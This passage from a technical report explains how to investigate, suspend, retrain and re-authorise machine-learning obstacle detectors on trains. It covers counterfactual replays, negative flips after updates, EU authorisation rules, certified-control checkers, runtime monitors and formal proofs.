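Heat maps, training records and test results are still useful for choosing which possible causes to list. In *SynRailObs* (2025), models trained on synthetic images of railway obstacles were tested on a standard detection measure. They scored between 0.497 and 0.637 in normal and rainy conditions, and below 0.5 in fog and darkness. Fog and darkness are therefore good candidates, but these averages cannot show what caused a particular miss.

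Software can also search for a change automatically. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) describes a method that adjusts an image step by step until the model gives a chosen output. An unrestricted search may find a faint pattern of noise that reverses the output but that no one on the railway could interpret. This would show that the detector is fragile but would not explain why it missed this person. Investigators should limit the search to things that can vary in practice, such as light, clothing, position and background.

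### When the altered image is unrealistic

An edit can change more than investigators intend. Removing the glare may also smooth away sensor noise or leave a faint edge around the lamp, and the detector may respond to those changes instead. Moving the person two metres to the left also changes what is behind them. The sham edit, in which investigators remove the glare and put it back, reveals some of these effects. If the score rises to 0.70 after the sham edit, the editing caused the rise.

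A stronger check is to compare edited images with real ones. Investigators can photograph a dummy at the same place with the lamp on and off, then remove the glare from the lamp-on picture. If the detector gives the edited picture and the real lamp-off picture similar scores, the edit is probably good enough. The weather and light need not match the day of the accident exactly, because the purpose is to test the editing method.

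Repeating the change on other recordings also shows whether the effect is general. Suppose the operator has 200 recorded scenes with a person and lamp glare, and the detector misses the person in 40 of them. With the glare removed, it detects 28 of those 40 but misses three of the 160 it had detected before, so the total falls from 40 misses to 15. Investigators have to count changes in both directions, because any disturbance will turn some narrow misses into detections. If the sham edit corrects only two of the 40, most of the improvement must come from removing the glare.

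A reversal is weaker evidence when the original score was close to the threshold of 0.6. Almost any edit could push a score of 0.59 over the threshold, whereas a score of 0.31 is much less likely to cross it by accident.

### When several changes reverse the output

In the table of invented scores, removing the glare or giving the person a lighter-coloured coat would each have been enough to make the train brake. The detector missed the person because of the glare and the coat together, so an incident report should name both as causes. The operator can do something about the lamp but not about what trespassers wear, which is a good reason to correct the glare first but does not make it more of a cause than the coat.

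The opposite can also happen. Suppose there was also thick fog, and either the fog alone or the combination of glare and dark coat would have been enough to hide the person. Removing only the fog, only the glare or only the coat would change nothing, so an investigator who tested one condition at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Testing combinations avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations doubles with each added condition. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can run in under a minute at 50 milliseconds each, but someone has to check that the edited images look right.

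A reversal also does not explain why the detector is sensitive to glare. Investigators need separate tests to find out whether the weakness comes from the training data or from the type of model.

### A standard of evidence for incident reports

Engineers do not always separate an established cause from a suspected one. Delseny and colleagues, following an existing definition, use "fault" for an "adjudged or hypothesized cause". Incident reports need a clearer distinction, because a railway may spend years and a great deal of money correcting whatever they name. For a learned component's output, investigators could use these terms:

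| Term | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An exact replay reproduces the train's decision. Changing this condition, alone or as a necessary part of a combination, reverses the decision, and a sham edit does not. Real images show the same effect. | Glare and a dark coat together caused the miss |
| Contributing condition | The condition lowers the score in controlled replays and raises the miss rate in real images, but was not needed for this miss | Rain on the windscreen lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.31 |
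| Hypothesis | A heat map, influential training images, a concept, a written explanation or an edit without controls | The training data contained too few people at dusk |

Investigators could treat the claim about training data as more than a hypothesis if engineers trained several models with extra dusk images and several without, and only those with the extra images reliably detected the person. Even a clear heat map could not justify this, because it does not show what the detector would have done in other conditions.

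If the recording is lost, investigators cannot run the exact replay. They could still report a probable cause, as RAIB did for the Cambrian Coast line, if they reproduce the miss with similar images and have independent evidence that the condition was present. For example, a witness or a maintenance log might confirm that the lamp was on.

Investigators should list every change they tried, including those that made no difference, because one reversal of the component's output in three attempts is much better evidence than one in 300.

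## Suspending, correcting and re-authorising after an incident

Investigators may need weeks of controlled replays to establish that glare and a dark coat together caused a detector to miss a person, but the railway has to decide within hours whether other trains with the same detector may keep running.

### Weaknesses shared by a whole fleet

A worn brake disc usually endangers one train, but a weakness in a frozen model is present on every train that uses the model. Suppose 200 trains carry the obstacle detector and each meets two obstacles a day, for 400 encounters a day in total. At an accepted rate of one miss in 10,000 encounters, the fleet will miss an obstacle about every 25 days. If the authority suspended the whole fleet after every known miss, the trains would seldom run. But a miss could also be the first sign of a much worse fault, such as a new version that misses half of all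 obstacles at dusk. If 5% of encounters happen at dusk, that version would miss about ten more obstacles the next evening.

Engineers can often tell these situations apart within a day by running the frozen model on stored images of other obstacles at dusk. If it detects the obstacle in every one of 300 independent examples, its miss rate in those conditions is probably below 1%. That rules out a disastrous miss rate, but not one of 1 in 200.

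The urgent analysis that EPSF describes can lead to the suspension of all identical subsystems, but deciding which ones are identical takes care. Two trains may use the same model parameters with different cameras, and a newer model trained on mostly the same images may share the older model's weakness. If the recording of the incident survives, engineers can run it through every version in service to see which ones also fail to detect the person.

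| Measure | Evidence that supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend all identical components | The detector gave a dangerous output within its scope of use, and nobody can yet identify or avoid the conditions responsible | It reported "no obstacle" with a person in plain view |
| Restrict the scope of use | Tests link the failure to a condition that staff or the train can reliably recognise, and the detector performs as claimed elsewhere | It misses far more people at dusk than by day |
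| Continue in service | The output was correct and in time, the fault affects only one train, or investigators found nothing beyond the accepted error rate | It reported "human", but the brakes failed |

Restricting when a detector is used can remove much of the risk while keeping it in service most of the time. In the earlier example, the detector missed one obstacle in 1,000 at dusk and one in 19,000 at other times. Dusk accounted for only 5% of encounters, but excluding it would halve the number of misses. The railway would still need a driver or another system to cover dusk.

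*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/545* (2018), which governs vehicle authorisation, lets the authority that authorised a vehicle type suspend that authorisation as a temporary safety measure. After a review, the authority may revoke or amend the authorisation. Suspension is a drastic step because an authorisation covers the whole vehicle. Switching off the detector and putting a driver in charge may be enough, if the authorisation also allows the train to run that way.

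### Why retraining is different from patching

On the Cambrian Coast line, engineers corrected the computer by changing where it stored temporary speed restrictions. When engineers change part of a written program, they can look up which functions use that part and test them. A neural network uses the same parameters to process every image, so adding 500 dusk images and retraining it to detect people better at dusk can also change its outputs at noon, in snow and in tunnels.

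The effects of a correction are easier to predict if it doesn't change the model. If the railway lowers the braking threshold from 0.6 to 0.3, the person who scored 0.31 will trigger the brakes, and no one the detector found before will be missed. The lower threshold will also cause more false alarms, which engineers can count beforehand by applying it to months of stored scores. They should check especially for smoke that scores above 0.3 for "human", because the train might then stop beside a fire. The railway could also remove the lamp or lower the speed limit at that site.

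### Cases that an updated model newly gets wrong

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured these flips on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained the old model on half of the categories, then trained a larger network on all of them. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the test images were negative flips. About 9.4% must therefore have changed from wrong to right.

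Adding the new categories without changing the network's size raised the error rate on the old ones to 28.40%, and the new model misclassified 9.15% of images that the old model had classified correctly. A railway that responded to an accident by adding a "bicycle" category to its detector could face a similar problem. Adding more pictures of people at dusk is a smaller change and would probably cause fewer new errors, but only a test on the detector itself can show how many.

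Updates to language models can also cause failures on tasks the old version solved. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of several models. On one set of programming tasks, the old models solved 43 to 125 tasks, depending on which two releases were compared, and the new models failed 10 to 17 of those. They also tested warning signs, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two models' outputs, but no sign worked best for every task and update. Engineers therefore can't rely on a model's confidence to find where an update has made it worse.

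### Different models from the same data

Part of the change comes from chance, because training usually starts from random parameters and processes the examples in random order. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on medical images, 50 for each combination of data set and network. The 50 models in each group differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main comparison, all but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best model in their group. Yet models in the same group disagreed on some test cases, from 1.2% in the most stable group to 50% in the least stable.

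In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied the sources of randomness one at a time, training 100 models for each. Changing the starting parameters often caused more disagreement between models than changing the order of examples or using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Models that gave the same label could also differ in which parts of the input their explanations highlighted.

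A retrained detector may therefore recognise the person because of a lucky starting point in training, not because of the extra dusk images. Engineers can check this by training ten new models on the original data. If all ten miss the person, the cause is probably the data or the type of network. Lockfisch and colleagues found cases like this that every model in a group got wrong. If only three of the ten miss the person, chance played a large part, and the detector could miss the person again after the next retraining.

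The same ten models show how many flips to expect without any new data. Adding images is another source of disagreement, which *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) treats separately from random starts. If retraining on the old data makes 0.4% of cases newly wrong and retraining with the dusk images makes 0.5% newly wrong, most of the flips come from retraining itself rather than from the added images.

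### What a regression test would have to catch

Suppose the old detector gets 2.0% of 100,000 test cases wrong and the retrained one 1.8%, but 0.5% of cases become newly wrong:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 97,500 | 500 | 98,000 |
| Old model wrong | 700 | 1,300 | 2,000 |
| Total | 98,200 | 1,800 | 100,000 |

The update corrects 700 errors and introduces 500. This is fairly stable, since it would introduce about 1,760 if the two models' errors were unrelated. The 500 new errors are 28% of that number, compared with 37% for the larger network in the ImageNet experiment.

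Even the improvement is hard to confirm with a smaller test. On 10,000 cases, engineers would expect about 70 corrections and 50 new errors, a gap of 20. Two equally accurate models that disagreed on 120 cases would show a gap of 20 or more about 8% of the time.

A regression test checks that a new version still handles cases the old one got right. Suppose a new version of a detector gets 500 of 100,000 such cases wrong. If engineers test 100 cases chosen at random from the 100,000, there is a 60% chance that they will find none of the new errors. Finding one is also not enough, because some errors are more dangerous than others. Suppose 480 of the errors are rocks that the detector now labels as trees, for which the train still brakes, and the other 20 are people it now reports as "no obstacle". Engineers would need to test about 15,000 random cases for a 95% chance of finding even one of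 those 20.

If all 20 are people in falling snow, and the collection contains 1,000 snow scenes, testing about 150 of those scenes would give the same chance. A regression test therefore needs many cases from each condition in the scope of use, including conditions unrelated to the accident. Engineers also have to keep the test images out of the training data, because the model may otherwise memorise them.

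### Reducing the number of new errors

Engineers can train the new model to agree with the old one wherever the old one was right. Ricci and colleagues combined this with a method that protects the boundaries between the original categories. In the experiment with the larger network, the combination reduced the share of newly wrong images from 6.14% to 3.49%, so more than half of these errors remained. The error rate on the original categories also fell, to 19.84%.

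For a railway, preventing new errors in the "human" category matters more than preventing confusion between rocks and trees. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) describe a comparable case at Fujitsu. They repaired a network that classifies images of cars, adjusting the goal of the repair to prevent new errors in one class.

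The old model could also be kept in use. Sheng and Lu tested a system that sends risky cases back to the old model, although only as a proof of concept. A train could run both versions and brake if either detects a person. The combined system would miss only people whom both versions miss, but it would raise more false alarms and need roughly twice the computing.

An update can also disturb the software that uses the model's output. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that changed predictions can disrupt systems built around an earlier model without improving accuracy. In a self-driving system, later components may depend on the perception model's internal values. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares three remedies: retraining those components from scratch, training them further from their existing parameters, or freezing them and adding a small layer that translates the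 new values. EPSF's detector passes on only categories and scores, but the same problem can arise there. If the old model scored clear images of people at 0.9 and the new one scores them at 0.7, the margin above a threshold of 0.6 falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

### Requirement R2 and gradual decline

Under R2, a monitoring process must ensure that each output stays accurate over time. EPSF also lists replacement sensors with a different sensitivity as a possible cause of declining accuracy, along with the ageing sensors, tinted windscreens and new signal gantries mentioned earlier.

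Question Q2.1 is how to monitor the equipment upstream of the model, and whether the usual procedure for assessing railway changes is necessary and sufficient. The procedure is necessary for deliberate changes, such as replacing a camera, which someone can assess beforehand, but it is not sufficient because sensors also age without anyone deciding to change them.

Even a deliberate replacement can affect the detector without anyone noticing, because the rules for vehicle changes let a maintenance team replace a part with another of identical function and performance without new authorisation. A slightly tinted windscreen may make no difference to a driver but still change the camera's image. The applicant should therefore list every part that affects the image and state how much each may vary before someone has to retest the detector.

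Operators can monitor gradual decline by tracking the component's scores on known objects. A train passes the same signals and platforms every day, and a depot can put a test dummy in front of it. If the scores on one train fall while those on other trains on the same line stay level, its camera or windscreen is the likely cause. If every train's scores fall at one location, something there has probably changed. Scores do not measure accuracy, so staff still have to label a sample of recent images.

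Q2.2 is whether anyone can continually monitor or manage changes in the real conditions. The railway largely can for changes it makes itself. Before installing a new gantry, for example, an infrastructure manager can send operators pictures of it to test the frozen model on. Operators get no notice of other changes, such as new clothing fashions or unfamiliar types of scooter, so they can only look for unusual images and review near misses.

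### Whether certification should expire

EPSF wants applicants to manage a "learning expiry period" and to describe how they will check that the training remains valid. Question Q2.3 is whether the certification needs a periodic review.

Reviews at fixed intervals would catch slow changes that trigger no alarm, but if a gantry is installed just after one review, the next could come eleven months too late. Operators therefore also need reviews after particular events. A useful review would test the frozen model on recent labelled images from every condition in its scope of use, because repeating the original tests would give the same results however much the line had changed.

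European law makes it difficult to put an expiry date in the authorisation itself. The European Commission's vehicle regulation generally forbids time-limited conditions of use. It makes exceptions where the applicant cannot fully prove compliance with the interoperability specifications or national rules beforehand, or where those rules require a plausible estimate. The authority may then require that real use confirm the estimate within a set period. This would suit a learned component, but neither the specifications nor the national rules had requirements for machine learning when EPSF wrote, so it is doubtful that the exceptions apply. A review in the operator's maintenance and monitoring procedures seems easier to arrange.

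### When a retrained model needs new approval

Two European regulations apply when an operator or manufacturer wants to install a retrained model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), the risk assessment method described earlier, starts with whether the change affects safety, as a new obstacle detector plainly does. The company making the change then judges whether it is significant, using six criteria unless a national rule applies:

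| Criterion | How it applies to a retrained detector |
|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | The train could hit a person, unless another barrier such as a laser scanner prevents it |
| Novelty | High for a company's first retraining, lower after several |
| Complexity | The code may stay the same, but millions of parameters change |
| Monitoring | Missed obstacles often go unnoticed |
| Reversibility | Good, if the operator keeps the old version ready to reinstall |
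| Additionality | Several minor retrainings may together amount to a significant change |

If the change is significant, the company has to carry out the full risk management process and have an independent body assess it. Otherwise, it only has to document why it judged the change not to be significant. The additionality criterion is especially useful here because small changes can add up. If each of ten updates makes 0.5% of cases newly wrong, comparing each model with its predecessor shows only that 0.5%, but the tenth model could get up to 5% of cases wrong that the authorised model got right. Engineers should therefore also compare every update with the last fully assessed version.

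The vehicle regulation separately places every change to an authorised type in one of four categories:

- **(a)** The change does not depart from the existing technical files, and the authorisation remains valid.
- **(b)** The change departs from those files and may need new checks, but no new authorisation.
- **(c)** The change alters a basic design characteristic, which creates a new version of the vehicle type but needs no new authorisation.
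- **(d)** The change needs a new authorisation.

A retrained model should not fall under (a), provided the technical files identify the model's exact parameters. Category (c) is also unlikely, because basic design characteristics are the parameters that identify a vehicle type. The choice is therefore usually between (b) and (d). Directive (EU) 2016/797 requires a new authorisation in several cases, including when the work may adversely affect the vehicle's overall safety level. In the worked example, a manufacturer could choose (b) because the overall error rate is lower, while an authority could insist on (d) because of the 20 people whom the new model misses.

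The company managing the change chooses the category first. If the holder of the type authorisation chooses (b), it updates the files and provides them on request. If another company modifies vehicles already in service under (b) or (c), it must notify the authority, which has four months to demand an application if it thinks the category is wrong. A retrained safety component could therefore enter service before any authority has looked at it. Agreeing in advance which test results would put an update in category (d) would avoid a dispute over the category after an accident.

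### Tracing versions and data

The vehicle regulation requires configuration management, which means keeping documents consistent and changes traceable throughout a vehicle's life. The authorisation file must remain in the European application system for at least 15 years, and then in an archive until five years after the vehicle's service life ends.

The useful records for a learned component include the training images and labels, the random starting values, the training code, the final parameters and the test results. If investigators find 200 pictures of people wrongly labelled "no obstacle", they can use these records to identify which model versions were trained on those pictures and which trains carry those versions. They can also start from a train in an accident and trace the data used to train its detector.

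### The safe.trAIn proposal

*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes how the safe.trAIn project would make such updates routine. Zeller and colleagues expect repeated updates because operation reveals errors, conditions change and new laws may require new tests. Updates to conventional railway software typically come months or years apart because reassessment takes so long.

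The process links the work of engineering the train, developing the model and building the safety case. Engineers first test a new model alone, then with the rest of the software in simulation, and then on the real hardware. On the track, the model runs in shadow mode before it controls anything. Each stage adds evidence to a structured safety argument, which an independent assessor reviews before release. Monitoring in service then supplies data for the next version. A shared store holds the parameters, data and evidence.

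Automation can collect evidence faster, but an assessor still has to judge it. Zeller and colleagues leave open how to reuse earlier assessment results after a change, which is probably the most important question for speeding up re-authorisation. Since retraining can alter a model's outputs in any conditions, an assessor cannot rely on last year's snow test results even if this year's update concerned dusk. Engineers can reuse the test images and the method, but they have to rerun the tests on the new model.

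### Fast correction and a frozen model

A slow process leaves trains running with a known weakness, but a fast one may replace that weakness with an unknown one. Staff shortages at the authorities add to the delay. *Revision of the ERA Regulation* (2026), a position paper from CER, the association of European railway companies, describes ERA as understaffed and calls for faster, simpler vehicle authorisation. It does not discuss learned components, but frequent retraining would add to ERA's workload whenever a retrained component needed a new authorisation.

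Restricting the scope of use gives the railway time to correct the model without leaving passengers and track workers exposed to its faults. During the assessment, the new model can run in shadow mode beside the old one. As calculated earlier, a claim of one miss in 10,000 requires 30,000 encounters, which the fleet of 200 trains would take 75 days to reach.

In shadow mode, engineers can review every case in which the two models disagree, and so find both the corrections and the new errors. If both models miss the same person, however, there is no disagreement to review, and finding the case takes an independent sensor or a human observer. The trial also has to include the relevant conditions, because 75 days in summer would provide no evidence about snow.

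## Designs that make a learned component easier to inspect

Finding out why a learned component missed a person can take weeks of controlled replays, partly because a single network turns the image into a label without producing any intermediate result that an engineer can read. Before authorisation, designers can make the component easier to inspect, for example by adding software that checks the network's answers or by splitting the work into stages, but some of these measures also create new ways to fail.

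### A checker for a clear track

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) applies this principle to autonomous cars. A complex, unverified controller assembles a certificate containing a proposed action and sensor data as evidence that the action is safe. A small monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient. The design calls for sensors to sign their data cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to submit but cannot alter them.

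The French company CLEARSY applied this idea to railways in a study for the International Union of Railways (UIC). Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes the proof of concept:

1. A U-Net, a type of network that labels every pixel in an image, finds the clear track in the picture from one camera.
2. Conventional software, called the safety controller, looks for rail edges along the proposed lines in a second camera's picture.
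3. The controller checks that the lines could be real rails, which means that they are parallel, 1,435 millimetres apart, and have bends and slopes that a railway could have.
4. If the path passes, the controller calculates the distance to its far end and reports this as the length of free track. Otherwise it reports zero.

The developers trained the U-Net with ten passes through 650 images from a train simulator game and reached about 90% accuracy. Henon describes the training set as rather small and unbalanced, and notes that cameras without zoom measured long distances poorly. According to the study, the network's errors do not endanger the train because the controller should reject any wrong path.

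CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) concludes that safety "relies solely on the controller", so nobody has to justify how the network works. This would help investigators because the controller is ordinary code, and if it accepted a bad path, they could find the check that let the path through.

### What track geometry cannot reveal

The argument works only if a valid pair of rails always means a clear track. But an obstacle can stand on the track without hiding a rail, although Henon maintains that only a clear track can look like two parallel lines at the right spacing.

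Suppose the camera is 2.5 metres above the middle of the track, and a person stands midway between the rails, 100 metres ahead. If the person is 50 centimetres wide and 1.8 metres tall, they hide the rails only between about 287 and 357 metres from the camera. The controller searches for edges only along the proposed lines, so it could report 287 metres of free track. Based on that distance, a train that brakes at one metre per second squared could run at 86 km/h. If the camera were half a metre to the side, the person would hide one rail from about 163 metres, still well beyond where they stand.

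The U-Net might end its path at the person's feet, but then safety would depend on the network again. The rails also provide little information about someone standing just beside them, whom a train could still hit because a train three metres wide overhangs each rail by roughly 75 centimetres. A neighbouring track also has the right geometry, and Henon mentions that multiple tracks need extra treatment.

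Henon's safety argument starts from the requirement that the reported distance always be shorter than the real free distance. Meeting it depends on four claims: a validated path really is free, the distance formulas are right, the code implements them correctly, and the hardware runs the code correctly. Established railway methods can support the last three, but the first is a claim about the world, which careful coding cannot make true. Henon reports no trials with obstacles on the track.

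Jackson and colleagues' obstacle check relies on a laser scanner, because each reading is physical evidence that nothing stood between the scanner and the point that reflected the beam. They call their camera check for lane lines "inherently less trustworthy". In one test, they raised a strip of tape on a platform so that it looked like a lane line to the camera. A check that combined the image with laser readings rejected the tape because it was not on the ground. A railway checker would also need evidence about the space above and beside the rails.

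The evidence supports only the conclusion that conventional software can check whether a network has found something shaped like a track. CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) calls the result a breakthrough, but CLEARSY has a commercial interest in the method. Its page about the project describes the company as a designer of safety software and systems and invites enquiries about custom-made ones.

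### When rejecting an answer is dangerous

A checker can be very good at removing false detections. Roßbach and Leuschel built one for three German shunting signs (*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, 2023). Each sign has two similar shapes at a characteristic angle. One sign means stop and the other two permit movement. The checker finds the outlines inside the box that a network has drawn around a sign, then compares their sizes and angles with the expected ones.

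On 28,283 generated images containing 43,638 signs, three networks each made between 3,545 and 5,944 false detections without the checker and between zero and three with it. The share of signs they detected correctly also fell, from 52–61% to 47–52%, because the checker rejected some correct answers. The checker could not recover signs the networks had missed, because it never received them.

In a later study, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, connected a real detector and checker to a simulated train in a shunting yard. They also tested a safety shield, which knows where the signals are and stops the train if the detector reports none at an expected position. They ran each combination 500 times:

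| Protection | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|
| None | 100%, but the train stopped almost immediately at a false stop signal |
| Checker only | 63.2% |
| Shield only | 82.8% |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% |

Adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe. In some runs, the detector first recognised a signal that permitted movement, which satisfied the shield. The signal then changed to stop. The detector recognised this correctly, but the checker rejected the detection and the train ran past the signal. When the researchers exempted stop signals from checking, the share of safe runs returned to 80.4%.

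Whether a rejection is safe therefore depends on what the train does next. In CLEARSY's design, a rejection sets the free distance to zero and stops the train. This protects against a collision, but stopping beside the fire in EPSF's example would be the wrong response. The recorder should keep every rejected answer and the check it failed, because otherwise investigators could blame the network for missing something it had detected.

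### Separate stages with recorded results

Splitting perception into stages gives investigators more points to inspect. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) describes this arrangement for the German project's driverless regional train. Some components detect objects, another finds the track, and another works out the train's position on a map. Software then combines the results and decides whether an object is in the train's way. The project requires engineers to make each component's inputs and outputs observable in proportion to its influence on safety. Zeller considers a complete explanation from sensor to decision infeasible.

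Suppose a train of this kind misses a person on straight track, and its recorder contains these results:

| Stage | Recorded result | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | Person, score 0.82 | Correct |
| Track detector | Track curves to the right | Wrong |
| Combination of results | Person is 2.1 metres outside the train's path | Follows from the wrong track |
| Decision | No obstacle | Follows from the wrong track |

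A single network would have given investigators only the last line, and they might have spent weeks testing how well it recognises people. With separate stages, they can replace the recorded track with the correct one and rerun the later stages. If the train would now brake, the track detector's error caused the miss. If it still would not, at least one later stage is also faulty.

Recording the output of each stage need not take much space. A track outline stored as one bit for each pixel of a 640-by-640 image takes about 51 kilobytes, or 4.6 gigabytes an hour at 25 images a second without compression. Lists of detected objects are far smaller. These lists must include weak detections, because otherwise a person detected with a score of only 0.31 at the first stage would be missing from the record.

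People also have to be able to interpret the results that one stage passes to the next. A network can pass thousands of internal numbers between stages, and recording them would help to check a replay but would not show which stage went wrong. Readable results could help identify the faulty stage, but if that stage is itself a network, investigators would still have to find out why it drew a curve on straight track.

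### Prototype and concept models

Engineers can design a network whose final steps people can follow, instead of applying an explanation method afterwards. A concept model first estimates named features, such as "head", "legs" and "between the rails", then calculates its label from those estimates alone. A prototype model compares parts of the image with stored examples and bases its label on the closest ones.

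If a concept model missed the person at dusk, investigators might find a high value for "between the rails" and a low one for "legs". They could correct the value for "legs" and recalculate the label. A prototype model might show that the dark coat resembled a stored picture of a signal post more than any stored picture of a person.

Both explanations are incomplete. A network still has to estimate the concepts, so investigators would still need to find out why "legs" scored so low. A prototype model measures similarity with its own internal numbers, which may not match what looks similar to a person. Concept values can also carry information that their names do not suggest. If the "legs" value partly depends on the brightness of the ballast, an explanation that treats it as a measure of legs alone will be wrong, even though it is easy to understand.

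Simpler models are easier to interpret but usually unsuitable for images. The white paper by Delseny and colleagues describes linear models as easy to interpret but poor at complex tasks with many inputs, and neural networks as effective on such data. Concept and prototype models are meant to be both interpretable and effective on images. Nobody appears to have measured how much accuracy they would lose on railway images.

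An interpretable detector could miss twice as many people as a standard one and still have almost the same overall accuracy, so a published accuracy figure is not enough to judge whether it is suitable for a safety function.

safe.trAIn instead examined which concepts an ordinary network had learned. For one network, the concepts "vehicle on the rails" and "human on the rails" had identical scores, and Zeller infers that the network was responding to something common to both kinds of picture. The project also tried retraining a network with images of a missing concept. Zeller lists heavy computation and the lack of clear guidance on thresholds as drawbacks.

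### Parallel channels and shared errors

The safe.trAIn design processes laser and camera data in parallel, using both AI and non-AI detectors. The project applies its 1% target for missed obstacles to the whole system and measures the miss rate on labelled test scenes. Two channels that each miss 10% of obstacles would just meet that target if their errors were independent.

Fog can break the assumption that different sensors fail independently, as in the freight train design by Gleirscher and colleagues, but sensors can also share errors that have nothing to do with weather. The same people may have labelled the training data for both channels and left out anyone lying down. Both channels may also depend on the same map, clock or software for combining results.

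Applicants should therefore measure how often the channels fail together. Suppose each channel misses the person in 100 of 1,000 test encounters. If their failures were independent, both would miss the person in about ten encounters. If both miss the person in 30, the second channel fails in 30% of the encounters where the first one fails, instead of 10%. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that an additional software implementation adds less confidence than people often assume.

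Parallel channels are most informative after an accident if they disagreed. If the laser channel detected the person and the camera channel did not, investigators can search the fleet's records for similar disagreements and see what the scenes have in common. They also need the rule that combined the two results, since it may have dismissed the correct detection as noise. If both channels missed the person, investigators have no disagreement to search for.

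### Monitoring the scope of use

A detector that is accurate within its scope of use can be dangerous outside it. In question Q1.7, EPSF asks whether the component's use can be monitored during operation to check that it remains appropriate. In Q4.2, it asks whether the component could itself reliably detect whether it is in its normal conditions, for example with enough daylight and not too much fog.

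Some limits are easy to monitor. The train already measures its speed and position, and a light meter can measure daylight. Visibility is harder to measure, but a train with a map can check whether it detects a signal or mast at a known distance. These checks need no trained model, provided the applicant has expressed the scope in measurable terms. For example, "no heavy fog" might have to become "visibility of at least 600 metres". According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, the project's work led to a German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, for describing such conditions on railways.

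Unfamiliar objects are harder to handle because nobody can list them all. safe.trAIn tested the PROWL method, which stores typical image features for each kind of object in the scope and marks parts of a new image that match none of them. In Zeller's examples, it marked a shopping trolley and a signal box, which were not on its list. It also marked a person whose pose hid the usual features. These marks could be a useful warning, but Zeller gives no rates for missed objects or false alarms.

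Meyer (2024), in *Safety verification of AI models and other AI works at ESTAS lab*, tested another approach, a monitor, on a network that classified 1,963 pictures as fog, rain, snow or sun. The monitor learns which connections in the network are usually active for each category, and raises an alarm if a new picture activates an unusual set of connections for the category the network assigned. Meyer reports many false alarms.

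Even a low rate of false alarms would cause trouble on a train. If a monitor wrongly rejected 1% of images and the camera took 20 a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. Limiting false alarms to one a day over 14 hours of running would require a rate of about one image in a million. Designers can make the system ignore brief alarms, but then the train reacts later to real ones.

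Most alarms may be false even when the monitor is fairly good. Suppose a train is outside its scope 1% of the time, and the alarm is on for 90% of the time the train is outside and 5% of the time it is inside. The train would then be outside its scope for only about 15% of the time the alarm is on. Staff who learned this from experience might start to ignore the alarm.

The evidence therefore supports answering yes to Q4.2 for conditions that ordinary instruments can measure, but not yet for unfamiliar scenes. Monitoring the component using only its own camera is also risky, because a dirty lens could impair both the detector and the monitor.

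Q4.3, on independent tools, also covers which would be useful in each of EPSF's three situations. A specialist team benefits most from the spare working copy described earlier. A team that has to decide quickly about other trains could use the log from a separate light meter or laser scanner. An operator who receives a report of a cracked rail needs another way to examine it, such as an ultrasonic probe.

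A monitor's log also helps investigators divide responsibility after an accident. If the monitor raised an alarm and the train carried on, they should examine the reaction to the alarm. If the monitor raised no alarm in fog that exceeded the limit, the monitor failed. If conditions were within the scope, the accident counts against the detector's accuracy claim.

### What formal proof can cover

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program or model has a stated property in every case the assumptions allow. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the 32 lines of code in their laser monitor check certificates correctly. The controller that prepares the certificates has about 2,160 lines, including libraries, and needs no proof.

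They also proved that a valid certificate rules out obstacles within the stopping distance that exceed a minimum width and height. Suppose neighbouring laser points in a row are at most 20 centimetres apart, and the first and last points are within 20 centimetres of the edges of the lane. Any object in the lane that is more than 20 centimetres wide and crosses the row must contain at least one point. If every point lies beyond the stopping distance, no such object can be closer. The same reasoning applies vertically. A thin pole or a cable could still escape detection.

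The minimum size matters more for trains because they need more distance to stop. In the earlier example, a train travelling at 120 km/h needed 556 metres. If a scanner's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, neighbouring points at that distance are 97 centimetres apart, so a person could stand between them. The proof would still be valid, but the property it guarantees would be too weak.

Proving more of the software correct soon takes a great deal of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose roughly 10,000 lines of code needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work.

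Neural networks pose an additional problem because engineers have no exact definition of what a person looks like in an image. They can prove narrower properties, for example that changing each pixel of a particular picture by up to two brightness levels would not alter its label. Such a proof would not cover a lamp that changed hundreds of pixels by 100 levels, or a picture of someone else. Gruteser and colleagues also note that these methods are difficult to apply to large networks.

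The same researchers had previously proved that the simulated train's steering was safe if perception worked perfectly. With a real detector and the shield, 17.2% of the runs still ended in a dangerous situation. The proof was sound, but it assumed perfect perception, which the detector did not provide. After an incident, investigators should check a proof's assumptions before looking for a mistake in the proof itself.

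### Assurance cases and safe.trAIn

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to evidence. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones that tests, analyses or reviews can support directly. The safe.trAIn project wrote its case in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows claims, assumptions and evidence as connected boxes in a diagram.

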